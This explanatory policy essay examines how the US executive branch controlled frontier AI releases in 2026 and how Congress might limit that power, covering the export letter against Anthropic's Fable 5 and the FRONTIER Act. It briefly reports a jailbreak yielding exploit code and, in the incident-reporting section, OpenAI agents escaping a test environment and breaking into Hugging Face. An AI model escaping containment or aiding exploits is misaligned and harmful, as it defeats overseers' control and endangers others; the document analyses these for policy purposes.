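# Can Congress Limit Executive Discretion over Frontier AI, and How Would a Statute Do It?

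## How the executive branch came to control frontier AI releases in 2026

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models. Bills in Congress usually define them by the amount of computation used to train them, often more than 10^26 operations. No federal statute sets when a company may release one. American developers made that decision themselves until June 2026, when the executive branch, meaning the President and the departments that answer to him, began making it in some cases. Officials sent one company an export-control letter, made a request of another, and then drew up an arrangement for reviewing models before release. They have not made the text of that arrangement public. Whether Congress can replace this practice with a law that binds the President depends partly on the legal character of each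 step.

### Statute, regulation, order and request

A statute is a law that Congress passes and the President signs, or that Congress enacts over a veto. It binds companies and officials until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. A regulation is a rule that an agency writes under a power granted by statute. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how agencies work, normally requires the agency to publish a draft, take public comments and give reasons for the final version. A court can set the rule aside if the agency has exceeded its power under the statute.

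An executive order is a written instruction from the President to federal agencies. It can direct how officials use powers they already have, but it cannot impose a new duty on a private company unless a statute or the Constitution authorizes it. The next President can revoke it with a signature. Donald Trump revoked the Biden administration's main AI order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An informal request has no legal force. A company may refuse one, but how free it is to do so in practice depends on what it expects officials to do next.

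Congress delegates power when it passes a statute that leaves a decision to an agency. For example, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department decide which goods, software and technology need an export licence before they can be sent abroad or released to a foreign person. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs this system through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The more loosely such a statute is worded, the more the agency decides for itself. Executive discretion is this freedom to choose whether, when and on what grounds to act, including the freedom to do nothing. It does not extend to founding new institutions, so only Congress can establish and fund an independent authority to test or license AI models, as the Brennan Center pointed out in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

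### From Mythos Preview to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit security flaws in software. Because this ability could help both defenders and attackers, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations for defensive work, through Project Glasswing. The announcement unsettled the Trump administration, which had come to office opposed to AI regulation. By early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block them. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

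The length of the government's review of each model was a point of dispute. An earlier draft of the President's order allowed 90 days, and Trump dropped that draft over worries that it would stifle innovation. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was the White House's AI czar until March, gave up his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days, according to media reports cited by the Brennan Center.

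On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the Director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Trump gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that would get the model early. The 30 days come before the developer shares the model with those partners, which may be well before the public can use it, although press accounts usually describe them as 30 days before release.

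Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. These are all forms of release approval, a rule that a model may not be released until a government body permits it. American writers often call release approval "licensing", which is easily confused with export licensing. Another clause, standard in such orders, gives nobody a right to enforce the order against the government, so a company that thinks officials have violated section 3(c) cannot sue on the order itself.

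The Congressional Research Service reviewed the order for Congress in July and found gaps. The order did not define "covered frontier model" and relied on existing appropriations to fund the work. It also did not specify what happens if the 30 days run out while government testers and the developer still disagree. The Brennan Center read the voluntary wording to mean that the developer could go ahead, at the risk of legal and financial backlash.

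### The June 12 letter

The order gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role in testing. Ten days after Trump signed it, the department acted on its own under export law.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was available to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the government directed the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The directive could reach people inside the country because export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil as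 a "deemed export". Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that a US official had confirmed Commerce sent the letter, but the department did not disclose the letter's legal basis. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein thought it was most likely an "is-informed" letter, which BIS can use to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without publishing a rule or taking comments. BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, June 12 was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. He found the legal theory plausible on its face but open to doubt.

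Both sides trace the letter to a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that Amazon researchers had reportedly found in Fable 5. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks, who had left office by then, argued the government's case. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. On this account, export control was a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

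Anthropic described something much smaller. It wrote on June 12 that the technique consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. But every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Neither account mentions a request to fix or withdraw Fable 5 before the letter came.

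On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger technical argument, because it named models that could do the same thing and the government has published nothing to rebut the comparison. But that evidence comes from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from it, and concerns only one reported technique. An official deciding on June 12 might reasonably have worried about what a better version of that technique would unlock.

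The administration's motive for the June letter was also in doubt. In February the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of Claude in mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a federal judge had found that designation unconstitutional. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter, though allies of the administration denied that it was connected to the earlier dispute. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, strongly criticizes the whole practice but acknowledges that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

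### What Congress asked and what officials answered

On June 18, Democratic Representatives Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent twelve questions to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in a letter that Liccardo's office posted as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked which legal provisions the department had relied on. They also asked whether it had followed the interagency and public-notice process that ECRA sets out for identifying emerging technologies and, if not, why it thought it could skip that process. Finally, they asked for the factual basis for finding an unacceptable risk of "military intelligence end use", the regulatory ground they believed BIS had invoked.

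Other questions were whether unrestricted models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them against the same standard. Others were whether anyone had first given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem, who would decide whether to restore access, and by what criteria. A published rule would have answered several of these questions in advance. Without one, the members had to reconstruct the legal basis from press accounts and conversations with experts.

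Access came back in stages. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations, on June 30 it lifted the controls, and on July 1 Anthropic restored both models. In the meantime the company had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff to work beside the testers and computing power for their research. After the controls ended, the company was still coordinating with officials over which further Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

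Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS, defended the process in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said that for is-informed letters "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process". Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. Kessler would not confirm or deny it. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, carried out such assessments.

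Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a flaw, but outsiders cannot tell because the evaluation is not public. According to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the June order.

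Ami Bera, another Democrat, questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that developers now knew what could happen if they didn't follow the process in the June order, and that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread. That answer is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "voluntary". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that major policy is increasingly made in private letters to individual companies.

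At the same hearing, BIS faced the opposite complaint. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, asked why it had not acted on an October 2025 letter in which four committee chairmen had identified high-risk sectors. The agency had added no one to its export blacklist since that month, the longest gap since 2008, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A statute that only restrains officials from acting would not address this inaction.

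### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI received no such letter, as far as is publicly known. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. It wrote that the government had requested this and that it had shared the partners' participation with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress, the administration approved a broad release. The government had thus delayed two companies' models, two weeks apart, the first by formal order and the second by request. OpenAI's agreement raises the question of informal pressure, which may be harder to limit by statute than an export letter.

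The framework followed in August. A White House official said it was complete by the deadline but would not say what it contained, Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Trump's order had classified the capability tests and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework. The official said that when things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

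Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people whom officials briefed on August 4. They told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase (*Scoop*, 2026). It excludes open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) anyone can download. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and officials from several offices, rather than one agency, would take part. Companies that were not invited received none of this information officially. Some in the industry told Semafor that these companies might stay out of the review simply because they didn't know enough about it. In the same report, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".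 The Center for American Progress, on the left, makes the same charge.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The act lets anyone request federal records, subject to listed exemptions. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group's Joe Allen argued that the administration had set up the process without "legal authority of any kind". That claim goes too far if the framework is voluntary, as its name implies, because officials need little authority to accept an offer of early access, but it is much more convincing if developers that refuse receive an export letter.

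The government replied on October 30. Officials found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which describes the letter and index that Protect Democracy posted. One of the records is the framework, which is seven pages long and dated July 31. The government now claims that it falls under the exemption for national security secrets, among other exemptions. Officials pointed to a May draft of an executive order as the legal authority behind the framework, but they withheld that draft too. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement with the plaintiff in September.

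The most informative entries are 28 records, nearly all emails, in which the government told AI labs which trusted partners were cleared to use a covered model before release. The government says it drew the names from confidential customer lists the labs had submitted. The first record is dated June 25, a day before OpenAI's restricted launch and more than a month before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing individual customers before they had finished writing down the rules for doing so.

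Neither the refusal nor the lawsuit had led to a published text by early December, but talks with the companies continued. On December 3 the chairs of the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of a "nonbinding accord with frontier labs", according to a Semafor report that Political Wire quoted in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). One goal is to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. A statute could require such audits and a court could enforce the requirement, whereas either side can withdraw from a nonbinding accord.

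### Two separate questions

Anthropic has asked for a statutory process for blocking unsafe models, and critics of the administration want one too. Whether Congress can bind the executive here depends on the Constitution and the courts. The President has some national security powers that do not come from Congress, and a judge may be reluctant to second-guess an official who invokes them. If those powers cover the release of a commercial AI model, Congress cannot remove them by drafting a statute carefully.

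Even if the Constitution allows Congress to limit this discretion, a bill can fail to do so because of how it is drafted. Suppose Congress created a new procedure for suspending dangerous models, with published standards and a right to go to court, but left ECRA unchanged. BIS could still try to send is-informed letters under the old law, and the White House could still telephone another developer, as it did OpenAI. To stop the letters, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only one the government may use. The calls would be harder to stop because they do not depend on any statute that Congress could amend.

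## The case for case-by-case executive power

The administration restricted two companies' models in June without asking Congress for new powers, and its officials have since argued that more regulation would do little good and might do harm. Trump justified the June order on the grounds that advanced AI raises security considerations "that require coordinated action across executive departments and agencies", as quoted in AM 920 The Answer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*. Kessler told the House committee in July that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", S&P Global reported.

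The argument for executive discretion is much older than AI. Alexander Hamilton argued in Federalist No. 70 (1788) that a single executive acts with "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch", which an assembly cannot match. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule applied the idea to terrorism in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), arguing that in an emergency the executive knows more and moves faster than the other branches, so judges and legislators should defer to it. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010) they added that elections and public opinion restrain a President more effectively than statutes do. Some lawyers also claim that the Constitution gives the President such powers. The practical argument does not depend on that claim, because it is that Congress would be unwise to limit the President's discretion even if it could.

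### Speed and surprise

A statute can take years to pass, and AI models change within months. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April but released Fable 5 to everyone two months later. A law that defined dangerous models by training compute would have become outdated even in those two months, because compute does not measure how well a model breaks into software.

The June letter shows how fast the executive can move. *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, from the newsletter keepingpacenews, reports that Amazon passed its researchers' finding to senior officials on a Thursday evening and that the Commerce Department's letter went out by the following evening. Congress could not have acted that quickly. But BIS was using a power that Congress had delegated in 2018, or at least its own reading of that power. So the episode is good evidence for giving an agency urgent powers, but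 weak evidence against legislating. A statute can let officials revise the technical threshold as models improve while still specifying what kind of danger justifies an order and how long the order lasts.

Defending the June order, Sacks offered something close to a standard. He wrote that officials meant it for models with a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities, such as Mythos, and not for incremental versions of existing models. The order does not contain that test. Sacks also called the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer", because developers could now comply without delaying their releases. One of the order's best-known defenders therefore saw no conflict between speed and a time limit. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, thought the order might improve on the informal practice before it. But he pointed out that it sets no firm deadline for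 deciding whether a model falls under the review, or for officials' advice on which partners may have the model afterwards. He warned that officials could use these gaps to pick winners and losers.

Urgency also fades. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, long enough for the government to write a page of reasons, but it had still not published any findings by early December.

Officials sometimes have good cause to act without warning the company. If BIS told a chip maker about a coming restriction, the company could rush its stock abroad before the restriction took effect. A developer about to publish a model's weights could do so within an hour of a warning, and nobody could recall the copies. The danger is smaller with a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can cut off access at any time, as Anthropic did within hours of the letter. Yet the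 August framework leaves out open models, where acting without warning would matter most. Axios reported that it expressly disclaims any restriction on them after release.

Critics object that Anthropic had no fair warning. If officials first asked the company to fix or withdraw the model, as Sacks said, they did not expect a warning to defeat the order's purpose. If they did not ask, the government skipped the warning and has never explained why. The risk of a rush to export or publish can justify issuing the order first and hearing the company a few days later, but not denying it a hearing altogether.

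### Secrecy

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. The June order classified the cyber tests and the score that brings a model under review. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) concedes that this secrecy may be partly unavoidable. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to score just below the threshold. A foreign intelligence service could use the questions to learn which attacks American agencies fear or already know how to carry out. Officials also have reason to protect the customer lists that AI companies submit in confidence.

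Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, supported the order but thought the secrecy went further than necessary. AI companies routinely publish their models' scores on tests of dangerous biology and hacking abilities without releasing the questions. He suggested that the National Security Agency keep a private set of test questions and let anyone submit a model for testing. His colleague Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, said that most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so the people training a model may not know whether the government's rules apply to it.

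Officials have withheld far more than test questions. In August the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the public would not learn the evaluation criteria, which companies the framework covers or who the trusted partners are. Allied governments could not plan around the framework either. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify for early access.

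The government's explanation has also shifted, since it claimed the national security exemption for the framework only in October, after a lawsuit. As for the June letter, Anthropic had already described the jailbreak on its website, so an adversary would have learned little new from government findings at the same level of detail.

CAISI's public reports would have been a natural place to compare Fable 5 with its rivals, but officials had reportedly halted them by June 10, two days before the letter (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

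### Expertise

Congress has no staff who can test a frontier model, while the executive has CAISI and the National Security Agency. Kessler told the committee that the government makes "its own independent assessments" of these models, though he credited that work to CAISI, not his own bureau.

That is a reason for Congress to leave technical findings to technical staff. It does less to justify the way the government acted in June, when the bureau responsible for the letter was short of experts. Kessler's prepared testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), does not mention Anthropic, but it told Congress that the bureau's enforcement resources were "spread too thin". He asked for 669 enforcement positions, up from 299, and for 38 more positions in the licensing unit for specialized engineers and technical experts. Later that month, a letter to the bureau about its staffing and slow rulemaking,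 posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cited a trade-press report of dysfunction and low morale there. If expertise is the reason to trust the executive, skipping interagency review was a mistake, or at least an omission the government should have corrected in the following week.

Kessler's better argument was that case-by-case action comes before good rules. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he described the restrictions on Anthropic as a step toward objective standards for the whole government. When a member asked whether public, industry-wide rules would follow, he answered, "I think that's going to happen." An agency facing a new kind of risk may well not know enough to write a sensible general rule, and it can learn from its first few cases. Courts develop law this way, but they publish their decisions with reasons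 so that other people can work out what the law allows. No other developer could work that out from an unpublished letter to Anthropic. Officials finished the framework 17 days after Kessler testified, and they kept it from the public as well.

### The President's answer to the voters

Trump has made the accountability argument in personal terms. On September 14 he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Boak (2026) reported in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) gives a more conventional version. This fact sheet, which covers the government's own use of AI for national security, describes a chain of command running from the people through their elected President. Applied to private models, the argument is that a President who blocks a useful model or lets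 a dangerous one through will suffer politically, while the staff of an independent agency will not. Sacks also put his trust in the President. He admitted that bureaucratic "mission creep" could turn the June order into an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, but he did not believe Trump would allow it.

Hamilton thought a single executive was safer partly because the public could easily discover who had misbehaved, but voters cannot judge a decision if they cannot read its criteria or learn what the tests found. They also cannot vote on Trump again, because the Constitution bars him from a third term. Sacks's confidence in him is no protection against a successor with the same powers.

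Critics worry most about favouritism. Rozenshtein, who called the June letter "standardless", noted reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick asked whether rival companies should expect similar treatment, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026). Trump added to that worry in September when he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things.

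OpenAI's experience complicates the charge that the government acted out of hostility to Anthropic. Two weeks later, the government delayed OpenAI's model too, though it did so by asking the company. The difference in procedure does not prove hostility, because OpenAI agreed to the request and Anthropic, if Sacks is right, had refused one. A published standard would let outsiders check whether hostility was the cause, and it would protect officials who had acted in good faith.

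### A lighter touch than a regulator

Sacks told Fox Business in June that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts", and that an FDA for AI could make it lose the race (*Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had compared the planned oversight to an FDA before the order took shape, but both the May draft and the final text disclaim any such scheme. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, made the most careful version of the argument in October. He said that once the government enters a field directly, it tends "to start to want to adjust the dials", and that this is hard to reverse (Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*).

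The delays in June were short compared with the 90-day review in the abandoned draft. OpenAI waited 12 days for approval of a broad release, and Anthropic waited 18 days to get its models back. An executive order is also easier to undo than an agency. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the first day of his second term.

But by Cairncross's own reasoning, the government should already be hard to dislodge. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), described the June order as voluntary in form but as building "significant institutional architecture", including the classified benchmarks and a review window that the government manages. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI went along with the limits on GPT-5.6 but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". An unpublished practice has no expiry date, but a statute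 could address Cairncross's worry by setting one, after which the power would lapse unless Congress renewed it.

Vice President JD Vance found it odd that so many frontier companies were "begging the government to regulate them", and said it felt like a Trojan horse. Large companies sometimes welcome rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. However, the private framework carries the same risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Stan (2026) criticizes this disparity in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Because the framework excludes open models, their developers avoid review for now, but they have no say in the rules and no easy way to see a change coming.

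### What this view would accept from Congress

The administration has not ruled out some legislation. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed an accord, which he called "morally binding". The companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. The accord adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). All of these duties fall on companies, so Trump could sign a law requiring them and still keep every power his officials used in June.

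A supporter of executive discretion could also accept a law that confirmed the Commerce Department's authority over dangerous models and paid for more testers. Sacks's position leaves room for a 30-day limit and a step-change test if officials could keep the exact threshold classified. He and Cairncross would clearly oppose a standing regulator with the power to approve releases. The argument for discretion also rules out a duty to warn a company before every urgent order, and an exclusive-means clause, which would make the new statute the only authority officials could use and so take away the export letters.

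The arguments from speed and surprise don't count against a duty to explain afterwards. The executive could give the company and the relevant committees of Congress written reasons within a week or two, with the sensitive parts in a classified annex. But the administration would probably resist even that. In the Protect Democracy lawsuit, it withheld a draft order that includes officials' discussion of authorities, according to Bot Mutiny. Written reasons would also give a judge something to review.

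## The case for disclosure, incident reporting and audits without release approval

Congress could require AI companies to tell the government and the public much more about their models, while still letting each company decide when to release one. Supporters of this approach think that officials improvised in June partly because they knew too little. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that even if the letter to Anthropic was justified, events apparently surprised the government, which then turned to powers not designed for frontier models. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), wants an agency to start building expertise now, because it could not do so in a few months once a more serious danger appeared.

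The approach also suits the poor state of testing. It remains notoriously hard to design a test that reliably measures what the assessor wants to know, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). A government that relied on such tests to approve releases would sometimes block a harmless model or pass a dangerous one. A private auditor can make the same mistake, but it would produce a misleading report instead of a ban.

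The fullest version of the idea in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Obernolte introduced it on July 23 with five original cosponsors, including Franklin and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It grew out of a much broader discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which Obernolte and Trahan had published in early June. Sections 3 to 5 of the FRONTIER Act contain the duties to disclose, report and submit to audits, and they would work without section 8, which creates a separate power to issue emergency orders.

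### What developers would have to report

The bill covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Every such developer must publish a report on a new model by the time it deploys the model, but doesn't need an official's approval first. The report describes the model's intended uses and restrictions and gives the results of the developer's own assessments of catastrophic risk.

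A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by helping someone make or release a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Information that anyone could find elsewhere does not count, unless the other source is also a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic defended itself in June by saying that rival models could write the same exploit, so this exclusion might not have helped it.

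Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

The case for mandatory reporting grew stronger over the summer. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, as LawAI (2026) noted in announcing an event on the subject. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs LawAI's US policy work, said there that voluntary reporting had proved insufficient and that he wanted mandatory reporting and the ability to investigate serious incidents. The bill requires reporting but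 provides very little ability to investigate. Officials must review every report a developer sends, but sections 3 to 5 give them no power to subpoena documents or question staff. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models.

The bill's definition of an incident would probably have missed the event that prompted the June letter. It covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A jailbreak that researchers find before anyone misuses it doesn't clearly fit any of these. The June draft would have covered it, because it included any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures. That wording might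 have sent officials too many reports of trivial jailbreaks, which was a good reason to cut it. But Congress could have kept a duty to report the few jailbreaks that unlock a catastrophic capability.

Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending during the previous 36 months count as "large" and have additional duties. A large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how it identifies dangerous capabilities, protects its weights and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. It must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows this framework. Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the Commerce Department, it must also send the department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. Without that summary, officials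 might know nothing about a powerful model until the company announced it.

A company counts as large only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test, so a laboratory that sells nothing could spend $20 billion on AI without qualifying. It would not have to produce a framework or internal-use summaries, even though all the risk from its models would come from internal use.

Under the bill, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed an annual statement of its owners and contacts and paid a fee. Officials cannot refuse the filing because they think a model is dangerous, though the requirement looks a little like licensing. The fine for failing to file is $10,000 a day. Most other violations of the disclosure and audit duties cost up to $1 million a day each, or up to $365 million for one that lasts a year.

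### How the outside assessments would work

The heaviest duties fall on "very large" developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same 36 months. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that roughly five companies qualify. Each must hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO judges whether the company's framework and other precautions are good enough, while the annual auditor checks whether the company follows its framework. The company must give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, systems and staff.

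Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation supports this design because it avoids writing detailed technical standards into law. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, which advocates the IVO model. He expects licensed verifiers to compete and improve their methods while the law holds them all to one public standard.

The IVO decides how often to report, but must report at least once every six months. It sends each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the company cannot ask for changes before officials see it. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended corrections. Within another seven days, the IVO must give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. By day 30, the developer must send the department that opinion and a summary of the main findings, and publish a redacted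 copy of the report.

Some problems have deadlines shorter than six months. When new information overturns an earlier finding, the IVO has seven days to file a supplementary report, and the developer's answer and the IVO's opinion must reach the department within 21 days after that. An IVO that believes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

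None of these steps delays a release. A developer could release several models between two IVO reports, and the IVO would judge the company's precautions as a whole, not necessarily test each model before its public release. A safety group already thought the June draft did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A critical report that arrives after an open model's release may be of little use.

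### What Congress borrowed from the states

Section 9 of the bill would largely displace the frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have already passed. All three require published frameworks, reports on new models and reports of safety incidents. California's SB 53 allows 15 days for most incident reports and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) allow 72 hours and set fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Both also require large developers to file ownership information, and Illinois also requires independent audits.

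The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the June draft with these laws. The draft had California's slower deadline, no ownership filings, and no duty to report a model that deceives its developer. The July bill changed all of these, and moved closer to New York and Illinois. Other changes went in different directions:

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that need an IVO | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
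| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Weapons named in "catastrophic risk" | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | The same, plus cyber |
| IVO reports | To the government | To the government, with a redacted public copy |
| Office in charge | CAISI, with $100 million a year authorized | A new Under Secretary of Commerce, with no funding authorized |
| Changes to coverage thresholds | Officials recommend them to Congress | Officials may raise thresholds by rule |
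| Protection for whistleblowers | Only for reports of violations of federal law | None |
| Expiry | After three years | None |

The cyber addition is overdue, since hacking ability prompted nearly everything the government did about frontier models in 2026. Dropping the expiry date is harder to defend, given Cairncross's worry that government involvement is hard to reverse.

Bullock thinks the federal version could improve on the state laws because the Commerce Department can write detailed regulations. He notes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. Illinois gave no agency explicit power to add detail to its audit requirements. A federal rule could set a minimum that xAI's document would have to meet, although Bullock concedes that this depends on the Commerce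 Department doing a decent job.

### How the bill limits officials

Section 3 requires officials to follow the APA's public-comment process for every regulation. They have 180 days from enactment to write three sets of rules, covering the minimum content of frameworks, the licensing of IVOs, and the kinds of changes to a model or framework that trigger new duties. Unlike the August framework, these rules would be open to comment from every developer before they applied.

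The bill also limits which auditors the government can choose. Before licensing an IVO, the new Under Secretary must find that it has shown its independence from the AI industry and that every element of its assessment plan is adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence after making any of the findings listed in the bill, such as that the plan is misleading or that the IVO has lost its independence. An official who wanted to reward a friendly auditor would have to make the findings required for a licence, and a company or rival could argue in court that the evidence did not support them.

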